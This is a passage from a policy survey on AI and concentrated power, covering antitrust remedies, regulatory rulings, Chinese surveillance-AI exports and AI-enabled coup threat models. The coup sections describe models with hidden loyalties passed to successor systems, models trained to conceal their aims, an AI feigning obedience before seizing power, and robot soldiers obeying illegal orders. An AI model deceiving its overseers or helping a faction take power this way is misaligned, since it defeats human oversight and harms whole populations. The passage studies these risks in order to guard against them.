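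### Remedies: equal access, neutrality and separation

The Open Markets Institute wants platforms that admit any agents to admit them all on the same terms. In its January newsletter, the institute compared this to the opening of telephone markets in the United States and Europe, when governments required the old monopolies to deal fairly with competitors. In June it published Sally Hubbard's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, which argued that agents should either work for their users or disclose that they work for a company. Hubbard's proposals included audits and a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to put the user's interests first, as a lawyer must with a client.

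In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) proposed stronger measures, drawn from the regulation of railroads, utilities and telephones. They examined the industry in layers, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications.

One of their measures is structural separation, which would stop a company from owning businesses in neighboring layers. Congress did something similar in 1906, when it barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Separation would remove a cloud company's motive to favor its own model. It would also have made growth harder for OpenAI and Anthropic, because both relied on cloud companies' money.

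Another measure is a rule against discrimination. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a report from Vanderbilt University, develops this for companies that sell access to their models while competing with the customers who build on them. It draws on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Such a rule would be less disruptive than a breakup but harder to enforce, since a provider could give a rival slightly slower service and blame a technical fault. It would also need exceptions, for example to let a developer cut off a customer who uses its model for cyberattacks, but a company could abuse that exception to get rid of a competitor.

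Narechania and Sitaraman also support public options, such as government-owned computing power for researchers and small companies. This would reduce dependence on private clouds. It would also give officials direct control over a valuable resource. Neo-Brandeisians generally worry less about government control than about private control.

### What courts and regulators have done

In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff used the agency's legal powers to obtain internal documents, so they could describe terms that outsiders had only guessed at. Some of the cloud companies had received rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to exclude other partners, as well as shares of revenue and spending commitments. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder to switch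 clouds, deprive other developers of computing power and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners' technology.

The staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law. OpenAI's later contract with Amazon shows that a large developer can become less dependent on one partner, although OpenAI did so by buying from another of the same few cloud companies.

The most important court decision came in *United States v. Google*. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, and he decided on remedies in September 2025. He refused to make Google sell Chrome, but he barred exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, and ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. Google could still pay Apple and others to make its search engine the default, though Mehta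 later limited such contracts to one year.

Mehta thought generative AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than almost any traditional search engine had been for decades, and he took this as a reason for restraint. But he also feared that Google would use its old methods in the generative AI market, so the ban on exclusive contracts covers Gemini. Google appealed the decision in January 2026, and the Justice Department and most of the states in the case appealed in February.

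The European Union prefers to set rules in advance. Its Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers," the largest digital platforms, because an ordinary antitrust case can take a decade. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give rival AI services access to Android features that Google's own services use. The order covers 11 features (Bologa, *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, 2026), and Google has until July 2027 to comply (BNN Bloomberg, *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU*, 2026).

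Apple had objected to a draft of the order, saying it would expose sound from a phone's surroundings and the contents of its screen to AI systems whose behavior nobody can predict. Apple has a commercial interest in keeping phones closed, but Bologa argues that regulators should still assess such objections on their merits, because a self-interested company may be right about a danger.

The Commission has been more cautious about AI itself. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* notes that it decided not to extend the act to generative AI services, and Open Markets Institute Europe complained that the Commission was failing to keep the law up to date. On December 8, 2026, however, the Commission designated the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers. The two companies must now let customers move their data and connect to other providers.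 Open Markets Institute Europe welcomed the decision and asked the Commission to investigate Google's cloud next.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which lets the authority set rules for the company. The status covers the AI answers in Google's search results but not the separate Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the authority proposed letting publishers keep their work out of those answers without disappearing from ordinary search results.

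### The case for leaving the market alone

Opponents of new rules can point to falling prices. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to seven cents per million tokens (the word fragments by which developers charge) in about two years. A company with a secure monopoly would have little reason to cut prices so fast. Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish capable open-weight models, which any cloud company can run and sell. Any company that charges too much for older capabilities will lose customers to these models.

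The market leader has also changed. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns a stake in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of companies' spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. The competition is real, but it is among fewer companies, since the three companies' combined share rose from 69% to 88%. Their contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rose only slightly, from 2,693 to 2,770 points.

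Critics of regulation also argue that lawmakers are focused on past competition problems. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* warns that rules designed around today's big platforms may soon be out of date, because AI could change how people find and buy things. It also notes that combining an agent with other products can improve quality and save users trouble. In *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous ‘Taxonomy Trap’*, Peters (2026), writing for a trade association that represents large technology companies, recommends using ordinary competition law after a problem appears. That would avoid restricting harmless conduct, but it can be slow. The Justice Department sued Google over search in 2020, and the appeals began more than five years later.

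The French figures for May 2026 offer these critics some support. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and everyone else outside the top three together hold less than 16% of the market. Those three companies would be expected to rank near the top if control of phones, office software and online shops decided who won. Two of the actual leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, own no major phone system, search engine or online marketplace. However, both rely on the big cloud companies, and the figures predate most of the new consumer agents, the products for which access to a person's phone and email matters most.

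Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, concludes that the structure of the market "is not settled." He describes four possible futures, depending on how interchangeable models become and how much they cost to build. Frontier labs earn the profits their investors expect in only one of them. If models become cheap and interchangeable, application developers gain. But companies that supply chips and computing power do well in all four, so a competitive market for models could still leave power concentrated among these suppliers. Gahntz therefore favors measures that would help in most of these futures, such as making it easier to change cloud providers.

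Competition can remove the commercial danger more easily than the political one. If a country had ten rival agents, a user who felt cheated by one could switch to another, but a government with authority over all ten could still order each of them to report on its users or avoid certain subjects. Opening phones to more agents would also create a risk that an antitrust lawyer might overlook, because more companies would hold the private messages and calendars that such a government could demand.

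## Democracy promotion: China's surveillance AI and its export

China's AI companies compete with one another, and all must enforce the government's censorship rules. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance also sell censorship software to smaller companies bound by the same rules. In *The party's AI* (2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Ryan, Allen and colleagues found that the rules have created a market in which companies profit by making censorship faster and cheaper.

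Democracy-promotion groups care less about the number of AI companies than about the government that gives them orders. They say the danger comes from cheap surveillance and censorship tools in countries where nobody can stop the rulers from using them. They blame authoritarian governments, above all the Chinese Communist Party. The victims they describe are dissidents, journalists, ethnic minorities and, as the tools spread abroad, the citizens of fragile democracies. They want democratic governments to set human-rights standards for AI, resist China's influence over technical standards, and support local activists and technology that gets around censorship.

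### Freedom House's yearly survey

Freedom House surveys internet freedom every year. For the 2023 edition, *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence*, more than 85 analysts and advisers used 21 indicators to score 70 countries on a 100-point scale. They argued that AI makes censorship, surveillance and disinformation easier, faster, cheaper and more effective.

Laws in at least 22 countries required or encouraged online platforms to use machine learning to remove political, social or religious speech that the government disliked. In early 2023, for example, Indian officials ordered YouTube and Twitter to block a BBC documentary about communal violence that took place in Gujarat when Narendra Modi, now prime minister, led the state. Indian rules then obliged the platforms to scan automatically for other posts that shared the film. Freedom House points out that automated removal hides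 the government's role, so rulers can censor more while provoking less anger.

People used AI in at least 16 countries to create text, images or audio that distorted political or social debate. That count is probably too low, because researchers often cannot tell whether AI produced something. The countries include the United States, where accounts linked to two Republican presidential campaigns shared AI-generated material about each other's candidate.

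However, much of the repression in the survey was crude. A record 41 governments blocked websites, and Iran executed two people for alleged blasphemy after they shared their religious views on Telegram. Freedom House also warned that debate about AI's "existential risks" should not overshadow the harm AI was already doing. AI ethics researchers make the same complaint about AI safety, although they usually mean harm done by companies.

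Conditions worsened in 27 countries and improved in 17 in the 2025 edition of *Freedom on the Net*, according to Freedom House's *Persistent Authoritarian Repression and Backsliding in Democracies Drive 15th Consecutive Year* (2025). *Freedom on the Net 2025* reported that, over 15 years, the indicator for manipulation of online information by governments or other powerful actors had declined more consistently than any other. It listed misleading AI content among the common methods of manipulation, alongside paid commenters and fake news sites.

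The 2026 edition, Vesteinsson's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, reports that conditions worsened in 16 of 38 countries and improved in eight. Iran had the largest decline. After the United States and Israel attacked the country in February, the government cut most Iranians off from the internet for about 88 days. Telecommunications companies later offered access to the global internet at five times the usual price to customers who agreed to surveillance. A government does not need AI to switch off a network, so Iran's decline is weak evidence about AI's contribution.

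Vesteinsson also warns that rules meant to control AI can become tools of censorship. In the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí, officials used a new law against AI impersonation to detain two online journalists. The journalists had apparently reported on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption, and the governor said the video was AI-generated.

### How Chinese surveillance technology spreads

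*Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (Weber 2025), written for the National Endowment for Democracy, examines four kinds of technology that could strengthen China's control over its population and spread to other countries. AI surveillance is the furthest along. The others are quantum computers, digital currencies, and devices that measure brain activity or immerse users in virtual worlds.

Hundreds of Chinese cities have installed a "city brain," which combines information from sources such as traffic cameras, energy meters and city records. Officials see people, vehicles and police on a single map, and software helps them decide where to send officers. In Hangzhou, the system clears a path through traffic for police cars, so officers reach emergencies sooner and protesters have less time to gather.

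Chinese surveillance AI has reached more than 80 countries, both democratic and authoritarian. A software vendor estimates that two Chinese companies, Hikvision and Dahua, held about 34% of the world market for surveillance cameras in 2024. Weber expects many of their customers to stay, because equipment from different companies doesn't work together and replacing it is expensive.

Some analysts doubt that China's methods can spread far. In 2019 Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole argued that most governments could not afford the equipment and would find it cheaper to copy Russia, which relies on repressive laws and intimidation. Weber replies that even Zimbabwe and Uganda have found money for high-tech surveillance. Chinese companies offer free trials and low prices, the Chinese state offers loans, and Ecuador paid for its system with oil.

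Other skeptics say China's control rests mainly on police and informers, which no country can import. Weber answers that other governments have had larger security forces relative to their populations. East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166 people, whereas China had slightly less than one uniformed officer for every 700 a decade ago. Chinese companies also train their customers. In Zambia, Huawei engineers helped officials get into the phones of opposition politicians after the officials had failed on their own.

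The objection about cost is much weaker now, but the one about people still has some merit. Weber acknowledges that some governments collect huge amounts of data and then use it haphazardly against particular individuals. Counting the countries that have Chinese equipment therefore overstates how many can do what China does.

China gains more than revenue from these sales. Its intelligence law requires Chinese companies to cooperate with the state, so data they collect abroad may reach Beijing. Better-equipped foreign police can also help Beijing catch Chinese dissidents in exile. Thailand, for instance, regularly hands them over.

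### Language models as censors

Language models let the authorities judge what people mean as well as search for banned words. Ryan and colleagues at ASPI tested Chinese models with 200 politically sensitive images and read procurement documents, company filings and more than 100 job advertisements for online censors. They found that the models censored images as well as text. AI now does much of China's online censorship, but the job advertisements show that companies still need people for cultural and political judgments. The researchers expect that need to shrink.

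The Chinese government has turned its political demands into numerical tests. Under a 2025 national standard, developers must reject any source of training data if more than 5% of it is "illegal or undesirable," and must test each model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk.

The state is paying for language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean because commercial developers see little profit in these small markets. Its stated aim is to monitor and control communication in those languages. It is also encouraging courts to use AI to recommend judgments and sentences, which could make it harder for defense lawyers to appeal.

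Chinese officials describe some of these controls as "AI safety," by which they partly mean the safety of the regime. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025) argues that Silicon Valley's use of the phrase leaves out abuse by governments. That is a fair criticism of companies that mainly try to stop chatbots from encouraging crime or self-harm, but not of the AI safety researchers who study coups.

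### Whether facial recognition reduces unrest

Procurement records show that officials want these tools, but they don't show whether the tools work. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government keep control and whether the government's purchases help AI companies innovate.

The four economists counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news outlets had reported in China between 2014 and 2020. They compared these with nearly three million government contracts, including 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang wanted a system that covered at least 30 million people.

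When unrest in a prefecture, a district below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), its police bought 0.20 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI the next quarter. This does not prove that unrest caused the purchases, because a fast-growing city, for example, might have both more protests and more money for software.

The economists therefore looked at unrest that depended on the weather. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home, but it gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. Weather matters most when people already have something to protest about, so they combined data on local weather with data on unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. They then used a statistical procedure to pick the best predictors from 18 weather measures and their combinations.

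Beraja and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations using only the unrest that these factors predicted. The exact size is uncertain because the procedure splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 splits was about 0.24. Weather alone did not predict purchases, which supports the assumption that weather affected purchases only through unrest.

To test whether the technology worked, the economists examined whether weather that usually favors unrest had a smaller effect where the police already owned more AI, and found that it did. Simply comparing places with more and less AI would have been misleading, because police buy more where they expect trouble. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so greater wealth or modernity probably doesn't explain the result.

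Police agencies that bought more facial-recognition AI later hired fewer officers, and more of their new staff worked at desks. This finding also matters to AI safety researchers, because rulers who need fewer officers depend on fewer people who might refuse an order.

The companies benefited too. The economists followed those that won a contract from police in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years of its first such contract, a company produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and some of these were for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. Police spending on repression thus helped fund innovation, which in turn gave the police better tools.

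Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their evidence depends on news reports, so the technology would look more effective than it was if better-equipped police were also better at keeping protests out of the news. The economists reply that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and that the study's counts of unrest closely match those based on Radio Free Asia.

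### Who buys surveillance AI

The same economists then studied international sales in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). They started with the sources behind a 2019 survey by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. They then added deals from company websites and news reports, for a total of 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China had 250 export deals and the United States had 215.

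Because large economies and close neighbors trade more of everything, the economists adjusted for distance and economic size. They also compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robots. China sold those other technologies about equally to mature democracies and to other countries, but it was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a similar mature democracy. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 42 points. American sales showed no such difference.

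Beraja and colleagues got similar results when they compared China with the rest of the world excluding the United States. This check addresses the concern that American companies might hide sales to dictators, which would distort a comparison with China.

Autocracies and weak democracies also became roughly seven to ten percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in a year when unrest rose by one standard deviation. The lower estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the higher ones only just pass it. The economists found a similar pattern in China's arms sales, but not in mature democracies, in purchases of American surveillance AI or in China's sales of other advanced technologies.

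The effect on importing countries is much less clear. Beraja and colleagues found that among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest had larger declines in the quality of their elections and related institutions. They don't conclude that the imports caused the decline, since a ruler who wants more control may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time. Imports from the United States were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less certain.

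The economists also found that, of these regimes, only one of the 21 with above-median imports during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 with lower imports. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in five. The evidence that unrest leads Chinese police to buy AI is therefore much stronger than the evidence that AI exports keep foreign autocrats in power.

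### Surveillance in democracies

The phrase "digital authoritarianism" ties surveillance to a type of government, and critics object that this makes a common practice look foreign. In an index of 176 countries, Feldstein found AI surveillance in at least 75, including 51% of advanced democracies but only 37% of closed autocracies. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. Feldstein compiled the index with one full-time researcher and some volunteers, and it recorded whether a country had the technology, not whether the country used it lawfully.

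Trade figures also show that demand for surveillance AI is not limited to dictators. Mature democracies made an average of 18.2 deals to import it, compared with 8.5 for other countries, though wealth explains at least part of the difference.

Democracies also use digital surveillance against political activity. Vesteinsson reports that federal law enforcement in Minnesota extensively monitored online activists who were organizing in response to the presence of immigration agents. Some surveillance products are also hard to classify as Chinese or Western. In 2024 Lenovo, a multinational based in Hong Kong, announced that it would bring a system for searching city video to Barcelona, using Nvidia technology. European companies have also sold spyware, and in 2023 the Biden administration restricted American business with two of them, Intellexa and Cytrox.

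Ryan and colleagues accept that predictive policing and automated welfare decisions have harmed people in democracies. They say the crucial difference is intent, because harm in democracies usually results from neglect, while in China it is "engineered by design." This defense is weak because the officials in Minnesota meant to watch the activists, and a faulty system that wrongly accuses someone of fraud harms that person even if the government meant well.

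A better reply is that independent courts, a free press and elections give people ways to discover and stop abuse. American courts, for example, have paused most state laws that require age checks on social media. During the 2024 Paris Olympics, authorities used AI to monitor crowd density and movement but not to identify faces. In China, a man successfully sued a zoo over facial recognition, but no comparable legal limits apply to the state.

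The export study partly supports this reply. The economists found no decline in electoral institutions when mature democracies bought Chinese surveillance AI. But they classified those countries as mature because their institutions were already strong, so the result cannot show what would happen if an elected leader weakened the courts before using the cameras.

Courts and elections can also weaken while a country still counts as a democracy. Half of the 18 countries that Freedom House rated Free in its 2025 survey had declined, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom House Report Reveals 15th Consecutive Annual Global Internet Freedom Decline*. The United States lost three points that year and scored 73 out of 100 in 2026. Freedom House therefore judges governments by what they do and is less one-sided than the term "digital authoritarianism" suggests.

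### The loss of American money

These groups relied heavily on funding from the US government, which they also assess. The State Department helped pay for Freedom House's 2023 survey, as did Amazon, Google and Verizon. Such funding can lead readers to suspect that the groups criticize the United States and its technology companies too little, although Freedom House says donors do not influence its findings.

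In January 2025 President Trump froze most foreign aid. The National Endowment for Democracy sued in March because the administration was withholding money that Congress had approved, and in August a federal judge granted it a preliminary injunction. ASPI's study of Chinese AI, published that December, received funding from the Human Rights Foundation, a private nonprofit.

Freedom House paused coverage of 34 countries in its 2026 survey and asked readers for donations. The pause is probably linked to the American cuts, but Freedom House did not give a reason. The survey is now less useful as a warning, because the governments of those countries can tighten censorship without losing points.

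### Abuse by rulers and seizure of power

Democracy-promotion groups mostly look for rulers who abuse power they already hold, though they know that people also seize power by force. Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline, These Basic Freedoms Have Been Hit Hardest* (2026) names coups among the causes of that year's losses of freedom, but a yearly score records a coup only after it has happened.

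The scores also cover countries, not companies. Freedom House discusses technology companies, and its 2021 survey was about governments' efforts to control them. But Freedom House treats companies mainly as businesses that governments should regulate or may force to censor, not as possible rulers.

If the government buying the AI model in the earlier example were freely elected and obeyed its courts, it would get a high score. If the company's executives kept a hidden way to command the model, or a few officials arranged for the army's version to obey only them, the score would stay the same until they used that control.

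The groups' remedies have a similar gap. Supporting dissidents abroad and resisting Chinese exports would not reveal a hidden command in a model at home. A democracy that builds up its AI capabilities to compete with China may make the problem worse, because a faction that took over its government would also control those capabilities.

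## AI safety and "AI coups": the Forethought report and the dispute over DOGE

A faction that wants to take over a democracy still needs many people to help it, or at least to stand aside. Some AI safety researchers fear that AI will remove this need. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published in April 2025. They use "AI-enabled coup" to mean a seizure of state power by a small group that relies on AI systems instead of human supporters.

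Two months earlier, Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who writes for the online magazine Tech Policy Press, had used the word "coup" for events already under way in Washington. In *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (2025), he argued that DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, was using the promise of AI as a reason to remove officials and their judgment, and that this could succeed even if the AI did not work.

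Forethought attributes the danger to a technical change, AI that can replace soldiers and officials. It worries most that heads of state, military officers or the leaders of AI companies could use this AI to take power from almost everyone else, and it wants developers and governments to limit what AI will do for any one person. Salvaggio attributes the concentration of power to a political choice that the people making it present as technical. He blames the Trump administration and the technology industry, thinks voters and Congress are losing power, and wants opponents to fight the cuts openly as a question of democracy.

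### Why coups have needed people

Plotters carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some with tiny forces. Forethought notes that 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

Each of these countries had many other soldiers who could have stopped the plotters but did not. An officer who hears of a coup has to guess what other officers will do, because few people want to fight for the losing side. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain. They may need only a handful of active helpers, but they need almost everyone else to hold back. That is much harder in an established democracy, where soldiers expect one another to defend the elected government.

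Rulers already in office also depend on people. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than obey. Robert Bork, who later wrote *The Antitrust Paradox*, was next in line, and he fired the prosecutor. The resignations alerted the public, but Nixon needed only one person willing to carry out the order. Sufficiently advanced AI might let a ruler replace every official and soldier at once with systems that obey.

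### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

Forethought is concerned with AI that surpasses top human experts at work such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. In 2025 it said such AI was far beyond existing systems, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

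The number of such systems matters as well as their skill. Forethought estimates that an AI company might be able to run one to ten billion copies of a human-level system by 2030. An AI system can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while an average American works about 1,800, so each copy would do the work of almost five people and the company would have the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers. This assumes that AI will use computation as efficiently as the human brain does. A footnote gives a much wider range that starts at five million, which is still more than the civilian staff of the US federal government.

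These workers might openly obey whoever runs the institution. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a standoff with a rival power. The head of state, as commander in chief, insists that they follow his orders. The developers train them to obey both him and the law, but nobody decides which comes first, so some of the robots will carry out illegal orders. This can happen without anyone planning a coup in advance, because leaders want obedient systems for ordinary reasons and have less time to test them in a crisis.

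A better rule is also hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may disagree about what the law requires, and a robot may have only the information its commanders have given it. Current military systems leave legal judgments to human operators. Commanders may not want a weapon that makes those judgments itself and sometimes refuses an order.

An AI system could also appear to serve the public while secretly serving one person. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is the most likely person to arrange this, especially if AI has already replaced the employees who might notice. If AI systems design their successors, they could pass on a hidden loyalty, which an army might miss if it tested only the finished product.

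In experiments, researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought describes such deception as basic and easy to discover. It is unsure whether this will remain true. Auditors will have better tools, and the training data might reveal a model's hidden loyalty. However, a company might refuse to show its training data, and the auditors' own AI might be much weaker than the company's.

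Finally, a few people might keep the strongest AI to themselves. A government might merge the frontier labs' projects for national security, or a company whose AI can do AI research might pull far ahead of its rivals. Executives or officials could then restrict access on security grounds and get better advice on strategy and law than anyone who wanted to stop them. They would also find it easier to install AI systems that are obedient or secretly loyal to them.

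In another scenario, a company replaces its staff with AI, earns trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make weapons and seizes the capital. Forethought warns that an antitrust case might move too slowly to stop this.

The scenario in which a president stages a coup looks more familiar. He puts all frontier AI development under a government agency and keeps the best systems for himself. With their help, he wins elections by landslides, monitors the population, prosecutes opponents selectively and invokes emergency powers. He finally dissolves the legislature. Political scientists call the earlier stages democratic backsliding, which elected leaders have carried out without AI.

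### How much the scenarios prove

Forethought presents these stories as illustrations, so their detail doesn't make them more likely. The best evidence is that even dictators have needed soldiers and officials in the past. Beraja and colleagues' finding about police hiring in China suggests that technology can reduce this need, though employing fewer patrol officers is a much smaller change than running an army without soldiers.

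Forethought accepts that the danger would be much greater if a single project were far ahead. If several labs have similar systems, the other labs can help detect a hidden loyalty in one of them or defend against an attack. But Forethought thinks the risk would remain serious even then, since a president or company executive could still misuse their position.

The other uncertain assumption is that armies will give machines control of enough force to carry out a coup. 80,000 Hours cites forecasters who gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon system by 2030. One such system would not be enough, although the examples from Gabon and Ghana suggest that an army wouldn't have to automate completely.

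Plotters might also hesitate to use AI that could turn on them, but only if they knew about the risk. An AI system that pretended to be obedient might help a group take power and then take it from them.

### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought wants AI developers to add rules against coups to their model specs, the documents that guide a model's training and describe how it should behave. The rules would require a model to obey the law and refuse to help anyone plant hidden loyalties in AI systems or evade a lab's security. Forethought also wants governments to ban partisan uses of official AI, buy military AI from several independent suppliers and make sure that no single person can command enough of it to stage a coup. More tentatively, it suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

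Because an insider might be able to remove such rules, Forethought wants outside auditors to examine models, training data and code, and labs to record how their staff use the strongest systems. It says a lab's security would have to work against even the lab's own senior executives. It also wants labs to share powerful systems with their boards, auditors and legislators from more than one party, so that the people watching for a coup have AI as capable as the plotters have.

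The rule that AI must obey the law does not settle who interprets the law. If models follow its exact wording, a plotter can search for loopholes that no human soldier would take seriously. If they follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, those people gain enormous power. If they defer to a committee, the committee could stage a coup itself. Forethought recommends testing models on as many strange cases as possible beforehand. This would expose some mistakes, but people would still have to decide which answers were right.

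A leader might also cancel the safeguards. Forethought replies that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic later tested this claim. Forethought adds that many potential plotters are opportunists who would try only if they saw an easy chance. That is a good reason to have safeguards, but it is less reassuring about a determined president who can replace officials and choose other suppliers.

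80,000 Hours warns that some safeguards against one group seizing power could help another. Closer government control of AI companies, for example, would make it harder for an executive to seize power but easier for an official. Publicizing the risk could also give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or persuade them to act before their rivals do. Partly for this reason, the group advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly.

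### Slower routes through money and information

A small group could also gain control through the economy, without seizing the state, according to 80,000 Hours. Governments benefit financially from healthy, educated citizens, who work and pay taxes. If AI companies came to provide most of the revenue, officials could neglect everyone else without losing much revenue, as the rulers of some oil-rich countries do. People could still vote, but the economy might change so fast that an election every few years would give them little influence.

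One country or company might even outgrow the rest of the world. In an invented example, a country with a quarter of the world's output uses AI to grow by 30% a year while all other countries grow by 3%. It would have more than half of the world's output after five years and more than 99% after 25. But it would have to keep its technology from spreading throughout that time, and it might lose the benefits of trade. 80,000 Hours therefore treats this route as speculative.

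People can resist such changes only if they understand them. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex supplies the AI advisers for a council that oversees all American AI development. When the president proposes to block one of Apex's mergers, the council's models predict economic collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their own AI assistants about the merger hear that it serves the national interest. The Open Markets Institute similarly fears the owner of a dominant assistant, but expects that owner to be one of today's large platforms.

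80,000 Hours says that researchers have studied this informational route less than the others, and is unsure how persuasive AI will become. The experts it consulted disagree about which route matters most. The organization is especially worried about groups combining these routes, since money can buy political influence and control of information can hide how a group gained either.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower change in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), one that could happen without anyone plotting it. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed them. Companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, each institution can drift away from human interests. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that restrains its companies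 may fall behind one that lets them grow, so people could lose influence even if everyone makes sensible choices.

One objection is that people would notice they were losing control and use their votes, property and AI advisers to stop it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that these protections could weaken together, because a richer AI industry can influence both politics and what people believe. In their scenario, all humans might lose control, including executives and presidents, whereas the other accounts describe extreme power concentration, which leaves a few people in charge.

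### Why a regime might become permanent

Most regimes have ended because the ruler died, successors had different goals, subordinates rebelled or an enemy won a war. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could remove all these causes.

They start with how AI could preserve a ruler's aims. A written constitution leaves later generations to argue about its meaning, but an AI system could store a detailed understanding of what the ruler wanted and apply it to new cases. Computers can also copy information exactly and use spare copies to correct errors. Suppose a piece of data has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted between checks. If a computer keeps three independent copies and uses the version that most of them share, the chance of a wrong result falls to about three in a million, and with five copies to about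 one in 100 million.

The regime would also need officials to carry out these aims. Human officials grow old, quarrel and change their minds, but AI officials could all be copies of a system that the regime had tested. It could compare them with the original and replace any that had changed. If AI systems also did the fighting and most of the work, people could not put pressure on the regime by refusing to fight or work.

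The remaining threat is foreign enemies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

They argue that such a regime is technically possible, which is little help in judging how likely it is. It would need AI that reliably does what its makers want, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee, and either a dominant power or very broad agreement. A ruler might also not want to fix every decision forever, and the same methods could protect a democratic constitution. Still, the argument explains why AI safety researchers worry more about a coup with AI than about earlier coups, whose leaders all eventually lost power or died.

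### Salvaggio's argument about DOGE

Salvaggio wrote three weeks after President Trump's return to office, when DOGE's young engineers were arriving at agencies and taking control of computer systems. Salvaggio calls AI a "technology for manufacturing excuses." If officials want to get rid of a regulator or a workforce, they can say AI will do the job. People then argue about how well the AI would work and stop asking whether the job should disappear.

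In his account, the administration first calls the civil service wasteful and presents AI as the cure. The AI only has to look like a plausible replacement until the staff have left, taking their knowledge of how the agency works with them. Whoever controls the new system's instructions can then change what the agency does without a public debate or a vote in Congress. If the system fails, the government has to pay the technology companies to repair it.

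Salvaggio's evidence included a recorded meeting with Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who ran the government's technology services. Shedd told his staff that shrinking the government created a "huge opportunity for technology and automation." Salvaggio also noted that a chatbot was planned for the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, and that Shedd wanted to store data on government contracts in one place.

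Salvaggio shares AI Now's view that warnings about existential risk help the companies, and adds that these warnings have persuaded legislators that only a technical elite can control AI. He cites the political theorist Langdon Winner's argument that nuclear weapons require a rigid, authoritarian chain of command. He suggests that officials who treat AI like the bomb may accept the same kind of control in ordinary government. This criticism does not apply to Forethought, which for much the same reason opposes putting AI development under a single project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

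The essay's technical claims have aged as badly as those in *Artificial Power*. Salvaggio called language models "word prediction technologies," denied that they make meaningful inferences about the world and said they would inevitably fail in government. But he also advised readers not to base their case on AI's limits, because the companies would keep promising improvements. He told them to ask who controls the technology, which matters more if it works.

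### What DOGE did

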